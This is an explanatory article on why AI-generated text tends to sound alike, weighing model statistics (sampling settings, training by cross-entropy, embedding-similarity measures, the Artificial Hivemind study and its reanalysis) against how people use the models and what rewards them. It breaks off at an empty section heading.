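# Why AI-generated text seems so alike: model statistics, economics and user behaviour

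## What sameness means and the two explanations for it

Large language models are programs that write by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people have used them to write emails, school essays, product descriptions and social media posts, and many readers complain that the results sound alike. The technical term is homogeneity, the degree to which texts resemble one another. Its cause is disputed, partly because several people make choices between a model's training and a text's publication, and any of those choices could make the texts more alike.

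If a thousand people with new jobs each ask an assistant to "write a LinkedIn post about my new job" and publish the first answer, readers will probably notice that the posts are alike. The model may have only a few ways of writing such a post. But the thousand people also made the same request, told the model nothing about themselves and changed nothing afterwards. Both explanations could be true, and readers can't tell from the posts alone how much each contributed.

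### Four complaints

The complaint that AI text is "all the same" runs together four things.

In the narrowest sense, sameness means that one model repeats itself, as when someone sends the same open-ended request fifty times and gets only a handful of ideas back. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 language models, calls this intra-model repetition and distinguishes it from inter-model homogeneity, where models of different sizes and families produce similar answers. If each model were repetitive in its own way, people would publish more varied text by spreading their use over five assistants than by all using one. Switching does little if the models also resemble one another.

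Sameness can also appear in finished texts, which different writers publish after prompting a model and choosing, cutting and rewriting its output. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a survey of research on variation in model output, lists sameness in text that people write with a model separately from sameness within and across models. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) also treats the homogenising of users as a separate effect. It is useful to distinguish repetitive models from converging writers because either can occur without the other. A model could give everyone the same draft and writers could still turn it into different posts, or it could offer ten very different drafts and every writer could pick the safest.

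The remaining complaint, that such text is everywhere, is about quantity. People usually call this text slop, a disparaging term for AI content published in bulk with little care. The software developer Simon Willison defines slop as AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed", which describes what people did with the text. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers et al., 2026) gives three typical features: superficial competence, far less effort than the result would have taken without AI, and suitability for mass production. Neither description includes resemblance. A feed full of slop would be tiring to read even if no two items looked alike.

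Homogeneity is different from unoriginality. A text is unoriginal if it resembles earlier work, while a set of texts is homogeneous if its members resemble each other. A sonnet copied from Petrarch and posted among a thousand job announcements would be unoriginal but unlike everything around it. Conversely, if a thousand people published the same reaction to an event within the hour, their posts would be homogeneous even if nobody had said the same thing the day before.

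The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who writes the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, claimed in *Sorry Ted Chiang, humans aren't very original either* that 99.9 per cent of human work is unoriginal. The figure is rhetorical, but if it is anywhere near right, a lack of originality cannot be what sets AI text apart. Hoel also noticed that critics accuse the models of two different faults, bland averaging and mimicry. Only averaging leads to sameness, because a model that imitated a different author each time would produce unoriginal but varied text.

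Sameness is sometimes desirable. Everyone who asks for the capital of France should get the same answer, and Dhingra argues that whether variation is good or bad depends on the purpose of the task. The complaints discussed here concern requests that many different answers would satisfy.

### How a model produces an answer

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes a language model's core operation as predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. The prediction is a list of probabilities. After "I am", for example, a model might give "thrilled" 60 per cent, "excited" 30 per cent and "nervous" 10 per cent. The software picks one at random with those odds and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a new list for the next token.

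A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to total 100 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the odds don't change. At 0.5, they become roughly 78, 20 and 2, so "nervous" nearly disappears. At 2, they become roughly 47, 33 and 19. At zero, the software should in principle take "thrilled" every time. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, note that a little randomness remains even then because of how graphics chips divide up the arithmetic.

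The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes all the texts a model could write as a tree. A prompt picks out a branch, and one answer is a single path to the end of a twig. A user who gets one reply sees only one path, which shows very little about how varied the branch is. This may be why each of the thousand job-changers can be content with a post that looks stale next to the other 999.

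Developers first train a base model on a vast body of text, with the sole aim of predicting it. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to turn that model into an assistant: fine-tuning on example answers, training towards answers that people or other models rated higher, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Sameness could enter at either stage. Rios-Sialer attributes it to both, and to gaps in the training data that predate any model.

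### Averaging

The best-known version of the averaging explanation comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who wrote in "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art" (The New Yorker, August 2024) that large language models "take an average of the choices that other writers have ...".

That line is part of a longer argument, which Henry Farrell, a political scientist who writes the newsletter Programmable Mutter, laid out in *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*. Writing a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices. A hundred-word prompt contains few of them, so the model has to make the rest, either by averaging what people have chosen before, which gives dull results, or by copying a particular style. Companies have little reason to sell anything more demanding, since their customers want results at the press of a button.

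Chiang has since put more weight on the prompt. In the interview *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025), Chiang described generative AI as "all about small inputs and big outputs" and compared it with Photoshop, which gives an artist many separate controls over an image, while a short text prompt gives very few. Chiang doubts that better tools would solve this problem for writing. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, Chiang could not say what a technology that gave writers more control over sentences would look like.

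Critics and admirers both remember Chiang's essay for the word "average", but about half of its argument is about delegation, which means leaving a choice about the text to the model. The model then supplies its default, and Chiang claims that its defaults are averages.

Still Water, in *Why your AI outputs feel "average"*, defends that claim as literally true, but calls Chiang's emphasis on an artist's labour naive. On this account, training places each word at a point in a mathematical space, with words of related meaning close together. When asked for the capital of Japan in the Heian period, the model combines the positions of "capital", "Japan" and "Heian", giving the important words more weight, and finds "Kyoto" near the result. Still Water concludes that the model is an averaging machine, because a weighted sum of this kind is equivalent to an average.

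The arithmetic is sound as far as it goes, but the average in it is taken over the words of one prompt. Chiang's average is taken over the choices of many writers, and one does not follow from the other. (The most likely answer, or mode, is different from an average too.)

Sourati and colleagues offer a more careful version of this explanation, without the vectors. They argue that prediction favours likely continuations, which smooths over outliers and reinforces already dominant patterns. They add that the training data over-represents some languages and cultures, so the text drifts towards the centre of a skewed sample.

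### Use

The opposing view is that people made text of this kind long before they had AI models. *Slop was never about the AI*, from the opinion column Obiter, goes back to the content farms of around 2010. These companies paid writers about fifteen dollars an article, often less, to fill search results with pages nobody expected anyone to finish. One of them, Demand Media, was commissioning about four thousand articles a day. In 2011 Google changed its ranking algorithm to push such pages down, affecting nearly 12 per cent of searches. The columnist argues that the tool "has never once been the variable", because in their experience poor context and a first answer accepted without argument produce rubbish, while full context and several rounds of revision produce work worth signing.

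Someone who uses the same model carelessly on Monday and carefully on Tuesday will naturally find that care makes the difference. This shows that how people use a model matters, but it can't show that the model itself has no effect, because the model didn't change.

The history is better evidence. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* describes Grub Street, the district of eighteenth-century London where poor writers produced pamphlets and hack journalism to order. Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary made its name a synonym for "mean production". Wright, in *AI Slop Is Older Than You Think*, describes nineteenth-century newspapers full of recycled scraps, and calls the practice a rational response to the market of the time. The insult "slop" also predates the technology. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, traced it to anonymous forums in the 2010s, where it meant films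 and other culture that users thought poor, homogenised and lazily made. The earliest post they found dates from February 2010.

Other writers attribute the sameness to audiences and platforms. Marichal (2025), in *AI Isn't Responsible for Slop. We Are Doing It to Ourselves*, argues that years of recommendation algorithms have taken away people's taste for anything unfamiliar, and that creators adapted to this before the models arrived; musicians, for example, moved hooks earlier in their songs because Spotify counts a stream only after thirty seconds. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a researcher quoted in Belshaw's *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, thinks the term is misleading because it blames a technology for what incentives and habits did: "Generative AI did not invent content farming".

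These precedents show that people will publish careless text in bulk when it pays, but none of these writers measured whether Grub Street's pamphlets resembled one another as closely as a thousand chatbot posts do. Several also grant that something has changed. Obiter concedes that the economics have, since a publisher can now produce a thousand posts for almost nothing.

The two explanations are compatible. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) accepts that the models converge on a statistical mean and argues that what follows depends on how people engage with them. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If averaging is the cause, the sameness should already be present in a model's raw answers, before anyone selects or edits them. It should appear in base models as much as in assistants, since both predict text, and a more detailed prompt should only shift the cluster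 of answers. If use is the cause, the same model should produce varied texts for people who tell it more and choose less obvious drafts, and hurried people working from the same brief should write near-identical filler even without a model.

Neither explanation would fit if base models produced widely varied text and assistants did not. The sameness would then come from the model, but as a result of changes its developers made after it had learned to predict text.

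### Splitting the variation

The law of total variance, a standard identity in statistics, helps to keep the contributions apart. Give every post a score on some scale, say from dry to gushing. The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from the mean, and it always splits into two parts:

*variation among all texts = average variation among answers to one prompt + variation between the average answers to different prompts*

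If Y is the score and X is the prompt, then Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X]), where E stands for an average. Here is an invented example with three prompts and four answers to each.

| Prompt | Scores of the answers | Average | Variance within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Announce my new job, keep it dry" | 5, 7, 7, 9 | 7 | 2 |
| "Announce my new job" | 8, 10, 10, 12 | 10 | 2 |
| "Announce my new job, lay it on thick" | 11, 13, 13, 15 | 13 | 2 |

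Answers to the same prompt have a variance of 2. The averages for the three prompts are 7, 10 and 13, which have a variance of 6 around the overall mean of 10. The variance of all twelve scores is the sum of these, 2 + 6 = 8.

If everyone sends the bare request instead, the variation between prompts disappears and only the variation within prompts, 2, remains. If people keep sending three different prompts but the model has only one answer to each, with scores of 7, 10 and 13, the variation within prompts disappears and the variation between them, 6, remains. Readers would find the posts more alike in both cases, but each case would need a completely different remedy.

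The 6 depends on the model as well as the users, so the 2 and the 6 can't be treated as the model's share and the users' share. Suppose people write the same three prompts but the model responds to them only half as strongly, so that the averages are 8.5, 10 and 11.5. A person who asks for something unusual may then get something only slightly unusual back, and the variation between prompts falls from 6 to 1.5 although the users have done nothing different.

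A single score can't capture all the ways real texts differ, so researchers turn each output into a list of numbers and use squared distances between the lists. The identity still holds in this form, and *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) uses it to separate the effect of a prompt from the randomness of repeated calls. When the outputs come from several models, the identity has another part for differences between models.

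Haase and colleagues made such a split on real output. They gave twelve models from late 2025 ten versions of a prompt asking for uses for a plastic bottle, ran each version a hundred times per model, and scored the 12,000 responses automatically. The wording of the prompt accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in the originality of the ideas, the choice of model for 41 per cent and repeated sampling for 11 per cent. The other 12 per cent came from the interaction between prompt and model, since some prompts raised originality in one model but did little in another. For the number of ideas in a response, the prompt accounted for only 4 per cent of the variance, the model for 51 per cent and repeated sampling for 34 per cent.

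These shares do not apply to the thousand job-changers. The researchers wrote their prompts to differ, with one assigning the model a creative persona and another telling it to avoid generic ideas, whereas people who all type the same bare request add no variation. Two lists of ideas can also get the same originality score without sharing any ideas. The experiment does show that the prompt can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which property of the text one measures.

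The number of posts does not appear in the identity. If people post ten times as often with the same model and the same mix of prompts, the feed grows from 12 posts to 120, but the variance of the scores is still 8. The number of posts affects sameness only when it changes the mix of prompts. If the additional 108 posts all came from the bare request, the variance would drop to 2.6.

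## How similar the models' answers are and how similarity is measured

To measure how alike a set of texts is, such as a thousand job announcements, most researchers use embedding similarity, a score of how close two texts are in meaning or style. Much of the dispute over how repetitive language models are is about how to interpret that score.

### From texts to a score

The calculation has three steps. First, an embedding model, a separate neural network, converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers. One widely used embedding model produces 384 numbers per text. Texts with similar content get similar lists.

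The second step compares two vectors, A and B, by the angle between them:

*cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)*

A · B is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions in the two lists. |A| and |B| are the lengths of the vectors, and each length is the square root of the sum of the squares of the vector's numbers. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

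The last step is to average the scores over all pairs. A set of n texts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so fifty answers require 1,225 comparisons and a thousand posts require 499,500.

Here is an invented example with only three numbers per text. The numbers in a real embedding have no such tidy labels.

| Text | Metaphor about time | Flowing water | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Time is a river" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
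| "Time is a stream that never rests" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "Time is a thief" | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The river and the stream score 15 / (√13 × √18) = 0.98. The river and the thief score 9 / (√13 × √13) = 0.69, and the stream and the thief score 0.59. The average for the set is 0.75.

The river and thief answers express different ideas but still score 0.69 because both are short metaphors about time. Real embeddings also reflect language, length and tone, which are usually similar in answers to the same request. A high score can therefore mean that two answers contain the same idea, or only that they answer the same question.

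Two pools of answers can also have the same average similarity when one contains two ideas and the other only one. Suppose a large pool is split evenly between two ideas, and pairs with the same idea score 0.9 while pairs with different ideas score 0.7. The average is 0.8, since about half the pairs share an idea. A pool in which every answer loosely paraphrases a single idea, with each pair scoring 0.8, has the same average.

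Similarity scores also depend on the embedding model. *Clinical Summaries of Social Media Timelines for Mental Health Monitoring* compares summaries written by people and by language models. The same human summaries scored 0.80 with one embedding model and 0.95 with another. These scores compare each text with the centre of its group instead of with every other text. Scores can therefore be compared safely only if they come from the same embedding model.

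### Counting words and counting ideas

A simpler method is to count shared words. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" share three of their five distinct words, so they look very similar even though the metaphors differ. Counting words can just as easily miss similarity. Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, gives the example of "First successful atomic bomb used in warfare" and "Enola Gay takes off for Hiroshima", which describe the same event without sharing a word. The same problem arises in fiction. Dhingra cites work by Xu and colleagues in which models wrote stories in different words but kept reusing the same plot elements.

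Another approach is to sort the answers by idea and count the ideas. A plain count treats an idea that appears once like one that appears a thousand times, so researchers often report an effective number of ideas instead. It is the exponential of Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a set is spread over its categories:

*effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)*

Here p is the share of answers that express a given idea, and the sum runs over all the ideas. If four ideas each account for 25 per cent of the job announcements, the effective number is 4. If one accounts for 85 per cent and the other three for 5 per cent each, the effective number is 1.8, although there are still four ideas. Counting is easiest when every answer is a single word, as in *The One-Word Census* (2026), which covers 105 models. With longer texts, someone has to decide which answers express the same idea, and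 a stricter or looser rule will change the result.

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making, compared models' answers using dates, which are easy to match however a model describes the event. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok for 200 dates in world history. The roughly 300 lists contained more than 70,000 events, although individual lists ranged from 49 events to 850. On average, two ChatGPT lists had 18 events in common out of 100, only slightly more than the 14 shared by a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list.

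Nobody asked people for such lists, so it is hard to tell whether 18 in 100 is a lot. Kayser-Bril was more struck by what was missing. The fall of Angkor and the destruction of Benin City in 1897 never appeared, although the fall of Rome came up hundreds of times and Hiroshima was in almost every set of lists. A score based on what two lists share can't show what all the lists leave out.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

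The best-known measurements come from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Liwei Jiang and colleagues. They took 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had GPT-4o pick out the open-ended ones, meaning those with many good answers. This left 26,070, including requests for a joke about electric vehicles and a smartwatch feature for older people. To check the sorting, the team showed each of 100 requests to three people, and a majority of the three considered the request open-ended in 89 cases. In about a third of the judgements, people thought a request had more than twenty reasonable answers.

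In the main experiment, 25 models each answered 100 of these requests 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair, and two models sometimes produced identical text. Answers to unrelated requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2.

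The researchers also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had written them. On average they came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would have come from one if every model had its own way of answering. The models' answers varied only slightly more when people thought that a request allowed more answers. Across 42 models, average similarity was 0.800 for the most open requests and 0.837 for the rest.

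In one example, the models' 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time appeared to form two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Finally, the team tried min-p, a word-sampling method designed to produce more varied text. With it, 81 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.7 and 61 per cent above 0.8. They concluded that developers would have to solve the problem in training.

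### One river and a long tail

A reanalysis from September 2026 disputes the two clusters, the strength of the convergence and the conclusion about training. The researchers asked 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for metaphors on twelve topics, putting each topic to each model 50 times. They also examined a set of 2,150 metaphors for time, shared by the original team and generated by 43 models.

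Claude Fable 5, a language model, read each time metaphor and noted what it compared time to, so the analysis did not rely on embeddings. Of the new answers, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river, 18.4 per cent to a sculptor, 16.4 per cent to a pickpocket and 13.6 per cent to a weaver. Many other images appeared less often. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some answers contain several images. There were 37 images, but the effective number was only about six.

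Of the original team's answers, 90.2 per cent used a river, 4.5 per cent a thief and 3.3 per cent some form of weaving. The second cluster was mostly an artefact of plotting the embeddings in two dimensions, so the answers look more concentrated than they did in the plot.

Much of the long tail of images comes from answers that offered several metaphors instead of one. Five of the 15 models did this, in 132 of the 750 new answers, and 26 of the 37 images appeared only in those answers. Someone who asks for one metaphor and gets one will most likely get a river. However, time is an unusually favourable example for showing similarity, because it was the topic, of the twelve tested, that produced the least variety within each model.

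The critics mainly object that the 0.8 threshold rests on a very weak comparison with pairs of answers to unrelated requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than those. They looked instead at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, with a language model's labels and by clustering the embeddings.

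| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs in the original study, with min-p | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to embedding clusters | 61% | 32% |

Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas pass the threshold for convergence, so passing it does not show that two answers are the same. Still, the original pairs pass it two to three times as often, and that difference needs an explanation. The size of the difference depends on the threshold, and at 0.7 the original pairs pass only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as often.

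Even this stricter comparison uses answers from language models. If the models share a style when they write about the same topic, that style also raises the similarity scores of pairs with different ideas, so the comparison understates how alike the models are. Finding out whether this happens would require human answers to the same requests.

The figure of eight models is similarly ambiguous. The original study compared it with one, the number expected if no two models gave overlapping answers. If the models were completely interchangeable, the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 of them. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models' answers overlap, but the models are still distinguishable.

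The repetition seems to persist in newer models. The 15 models in the reanalysis were mostly newer, and the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with the original result.

The original team posted a revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* in October 2026, a month after the reanalysis. The revision uses softer wording about the clusters and the need for changes in training, but keeps the weaver as a secondary cluster. The paper also concedes that the river-and-weaver pattern may oversimplify how people express themselves and that embeddings may miss some creative variation.

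### Asking differently

Min-p's failure is weak evidence that training is the only remedy, because other methods might still work. Critics also argue that the human evaluations run by min-p's own inventors never showed that it increased variety. The researchers therefore tried changing the prompt. In separate versions, they added the word "creative", asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain, and told the model to work out which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery worked best.

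All five rewordings increased the variety of the embeddings. The critics' main measure was effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers vary (calculated as the exponential of the entropy of each direction's share of the variation). With the poet prompt, effective rank rose from 17.4 to 28.9 on average within a single model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models' answers together. The differences between models grew much less, from 6.5 to 8.1. Similarly, in *IDEAFix* (2026), a test of prompts meant to free models from obvious ideas, better prompts made individual ideas rarer and more novel, but different models' ideas stayed close together.

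Whether the rewordings produced more ideas is less clear. Under the strongest of them, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the answers that a language model could classify to about 35 per cent. But the share of answers the model couldn't classify rose from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0 with the poet prompt, a change small enough to be due to chance. The critics didn't measure quality, so some of the new metaphors may be worse.

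This shows that a model can write a wider range of answers than it gives to a bare request. The company that runs the assistant could add such instructions itself, so a thousand job-changers would not all need to learn to prompt like this.

### The same task for people

The most serious gap in *Artificial Hivemind* may be that it has no human answers to compare with the models'. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. If most people would also write about a river, the models are reproducing a human habit, which is a different fault from narrowing what people would have written. The critics did ask people to answer three of the prompts, but discarded the answers because they suspected that most had come from language models.

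In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. One asks for creative uses of an everyday object, such as a fork or a hammer. Another gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to twenty words, each the next to come to mind. The third asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. They embedded each whole answer and measured the distance between answers as 1 minus cosine similarity, so higher numbers mean more variety.

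| Task | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Uses for an object, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, and slightly better on two of the three tests, but as a group they were less varied. Using models from different companies added little variety. Five versions of Llama had an average distance of 0.441 on object uses, compared with 0.445 for unrelated models given the same objects.

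Wenger and Kenett also tried to rule out shared formatting as the explanation. They reworded the request until the models' answers were about as short as people's, and then compared only one-word answers. The gap between models and people shrank from 0.28 to 0.14, so format or length may account for part of it. Telling the models to be bold and promising them 200 dollars for the highest score raised their average distance to 0.576, well below the human figure. Oddly, telling them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492.

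The human participants came from an online platform, and some may have used chatbots. That would probably have made their answers more alike and the measured gap too small. To check, Wenger and Kenett looked at answers that other researchers had collected in person before language models became widespread. These were more varied on object uses and slightly less varied on the other two tests. The journal version of the study, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), reaches the same conclusion.

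Counting words shows the similarity more starkly and doesn't require embeddings. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with a range of mostly older models on the test that asks for ten unrelated words. GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of its lists, and GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70 per cent. The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4 per cent of lists.

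That comparison is between one model answering many times and many people answering once each. A single person who took the test 500 times would repeat words too. But it is the right comparison for a world in which thousands of people make the same request to the same assistant. GPT-4 also scored higher on the test than the average person, which shows that answers can score well individually and still be alike. Raising the temperature made GPT-4 repeat itself less and improved its scores further.

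Dong and Yakura's experiment in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) is the closest match to the time metaphors. They asked native and non-native English speakers to write creative metaphors on set topics, some without AI and some with its help. They then wrote a persona for each participant, with the same age, sex, education, first language and other traits, and had three models do the same tasks in character. This design gives the models far more information than a bare request does, and it removes the objection that one model is standing in for many people.

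Every simulated group was still less varied than every human group, including the people who had received ideas from an AI. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3 per cent of the diversity of people writing alone. Having the non-native personas write in their own languages and then translate narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Higher temperatures also increased diversity, but the gains were limited except with GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2, when about one word in seven was gibberish.

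These experiments partly answer the critics' objection. They establish that models concentrate on fewer ideas than people do on several creative tasks, including metaphors, but nobody has given the real requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to a large group of people known to be working without AI. The pattern also does not hold for every kind of writing. In *Clinical Summaries of Social Media Timelines for Mental Health Monitoring*, a Llama model with a simple prompt wrote more varied summaries than people did, with an average similarity of 0.83 against 0.86, while a pair of more elaborate systems both scored 0.89. The size of the gap between models and people depends on the comparison. In one, the best simulation has three quarters of human variety, and in another, a model repeats its most common word more than sixty times as often as people repeat theirs.

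## Whether predicting text amounts to averaging it

According to the averaging explanation, the gap between models and people comes from how models learn, because a program that predicts text must settle near the middle of its training data. The claim is testable because training minimises an exactly defined quantity.

### What training rewards

To train a base model, developers run it over real text and penalise it at every token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the writer actually used. If the writer used "river", a model that gave "river" 40 per cent incurs a penalty of 0.92, and a model that gave it 1 per cent incurs 4.61. The average penalty is the cross-entropy:

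*cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)*

Here p(x) is the share of writers who continue with x, q(x) is the model's probability for x, and the sum runs over all possible continuations.

Suppose 40 of 100 writers call time a river and the other 60 call it something else. A model that gives "river" a probability of q then has an average penalty of −0.4 ln q − 0.6 ln(1 − q).

| Model's probability for "river" | Average penalty |
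|---|---|
| 20% | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 1.82 |

The penalty is lowest at exactly 40 per cent. With any number of continuations, it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the writers' shares, because the cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by Σ p ln(p/q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two match. A collapsed model that nearly always produces "river" therefore predicts text badly, and a perfectly fitted one produces "river" 40 per cent of the time and other continuations, such as thieves and weavers, as often as writers do.

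Neither model averages the metaphors, since there is no midpoint between a river and a thief. The collapsed model returns the mode, the single most likely answer. If half of all job announcements score 5 on a scale from dry to gushing and the other half score 15, the mean is 10, a tone that nobody used. A program penalized by the squared distance from the right score would settle on 10, but language models don't train on that penalty. A model fitted by cross-entropy would write half its announcements at 5 and half at 15, while a collapsed model would write them all at 5 or all at 15.

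No real model fits its training text perfectly, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models should still be close to calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose a model assigns 70 per cent confidence to its answers to some set of questions, but only 60 per cent of them are right. Slightly lowering its confidence in all of them would reduce the penalty, and training is likely to make such an easy improvement.

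To test this, they drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and compared the size of the largest group with how often it was correct. Nearly all the base models, including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering, because a model can't adjust its confidence in an answer it hasn't worked out.

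### People's next words

A model whose confidence matches its accuracy does not necessarily match the variety of many writers. Ilia and Aziz (2024) point out in *Predict the Next Word* that matching this variety is difficult because most passages are unique, so a model is trained on one continuation of each and has to infer the others from similar text.

The comparison used a collection in which about 40 people had supplied the next word for each of 2,687 openings. The score for each opening was half the sum of the absolute differences between the share of people who chose each word and the probability the model gave it, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. GPT-2 and BLOOM, two base models, scored 0.64 and 0.61 on average, and ChatGPT scored 0.76. Two halves of the human answers differed by 0.42 because 20 people are a small sample, so even a perfect model would not have scored much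 below that. All three models are old, but ChatGPT, the assistant, matched people less closely than the two models that had only learned to predict text.

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found that base models' predictions were less concentrated than people's answers, which is the opposite of what readers complain about. They took 3,085 sentence openings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", and compared at least 100 human answers to each with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of small open models. The models gave a probability of only about 25 per cent to words that three in four people gave. Part of the gap may come from the task, because a person in an experiment probably gives the first word that comes to mind, whereas writers choose all sorts of words after such openings.

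*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found that base models' writing becomes more random as it goes on, while human writing does not. In training, a model always continues human text, but in use it continues its own, so one odd word makes further odd words more likely. For encyclopaedia articles and stories, randomness grew nearly as much in models with about 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as in much smaller ones.

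### How sampling settings favour the mode

Companies therefore have a practical reason to suppress unlikely words. One way is to lower the temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Another is truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the shortest list of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90 per cent. Min-p keeps every token that is at least, say, a tenth as likely as the most likely one.

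Suppose that 40 of the hundred writers chose a river, 25 a thief and 15 a weaver, while the other 20 each chose an image no one else did. Suppose also that the model's probabilities match these shares exactly and that each image is a single token. The last column shows the effective number of images, which gives rare images less weight.

| Setting | River | Thief | Weaver | The 20 rare images together | Effective number |
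|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, nothing removed | 40% | 25% | 15% | 20% | 6.8 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 44% | 28% | 17% | 11% | 4.5 |
| Min-p of 0.1 | 50% | 31% | 19% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 65% | 25% | 9% | 1% | 2.5 |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

A model can thus learn the writers' habits exactly and still produce repetitive text because of the sampling settings the company chooses. But settings explain only part of the sameness. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, varied these settings for a small fine-tuned model that wrote metaphors about five topics. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39 per cent of the answers on average. Removing the top-p cutoff lowered this to 30 per cent, and tightening it to 0.7 raised it to 48 per cent. The most common image changed for only one topic,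 under one setting.

Raising the temperature does not simply undo the loss of variety. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the lists of next-token probabilities in 14 models and found that the probabilities fall too steeply at the top and that, further down, good continuations are mixed with nonsense. A higher temperature makes both the good continuations and the nonsense more likely.

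Sometimes the only problem is the steepness of the distribution. When the researchers asked a Llama model for a random US state and kept exactly as many of its top tokens as there were valid ones, they could recover the full variety without errors. The model had ranked the valid tokens above everything else but had given a few of them most of the probability. Ordinary truncation rules failed because they set the cutoff without information about where the valid tokens end. In story writing, the ranking itself was unreliable, so no cutoff could keep all the good continuations and exclude the bad ones.

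### Where "average" is a fair description

A model's probabilities are averages in a real sense. If 40 out of a hundred writers call time a river, a model that matches them gives the phrase a probability of 40 per cent, which is the mean of their choices. When a prompt reveals nothing about its author, the probabilities combine the choices of everyone who might have written it. Chiang's remark that models take an average of other writers' choices describes these probabilities well. But the model generates text by sampling from them, and a thousand samples could be as varied as the work of a thousand writers.

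"Average" is also roughly accurate for qualities that vary by degree, such as length or warmth, if most writers cluster around the middle. The mode and the mean are then nearly the same, so a model that returns the mode also returns something close to the mean.

Always choosing the most likely option, however, makes a whole text more ordinary than ordinary writing. Suppose a writer takes the most common option nine times in ten, independently each time. A passage that involves a hundred choices will contain about ten uncommon ones. Only about one such passage in 38,000 would contain none, but a model at temperature zero would write that passage every time.

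### The one-word census

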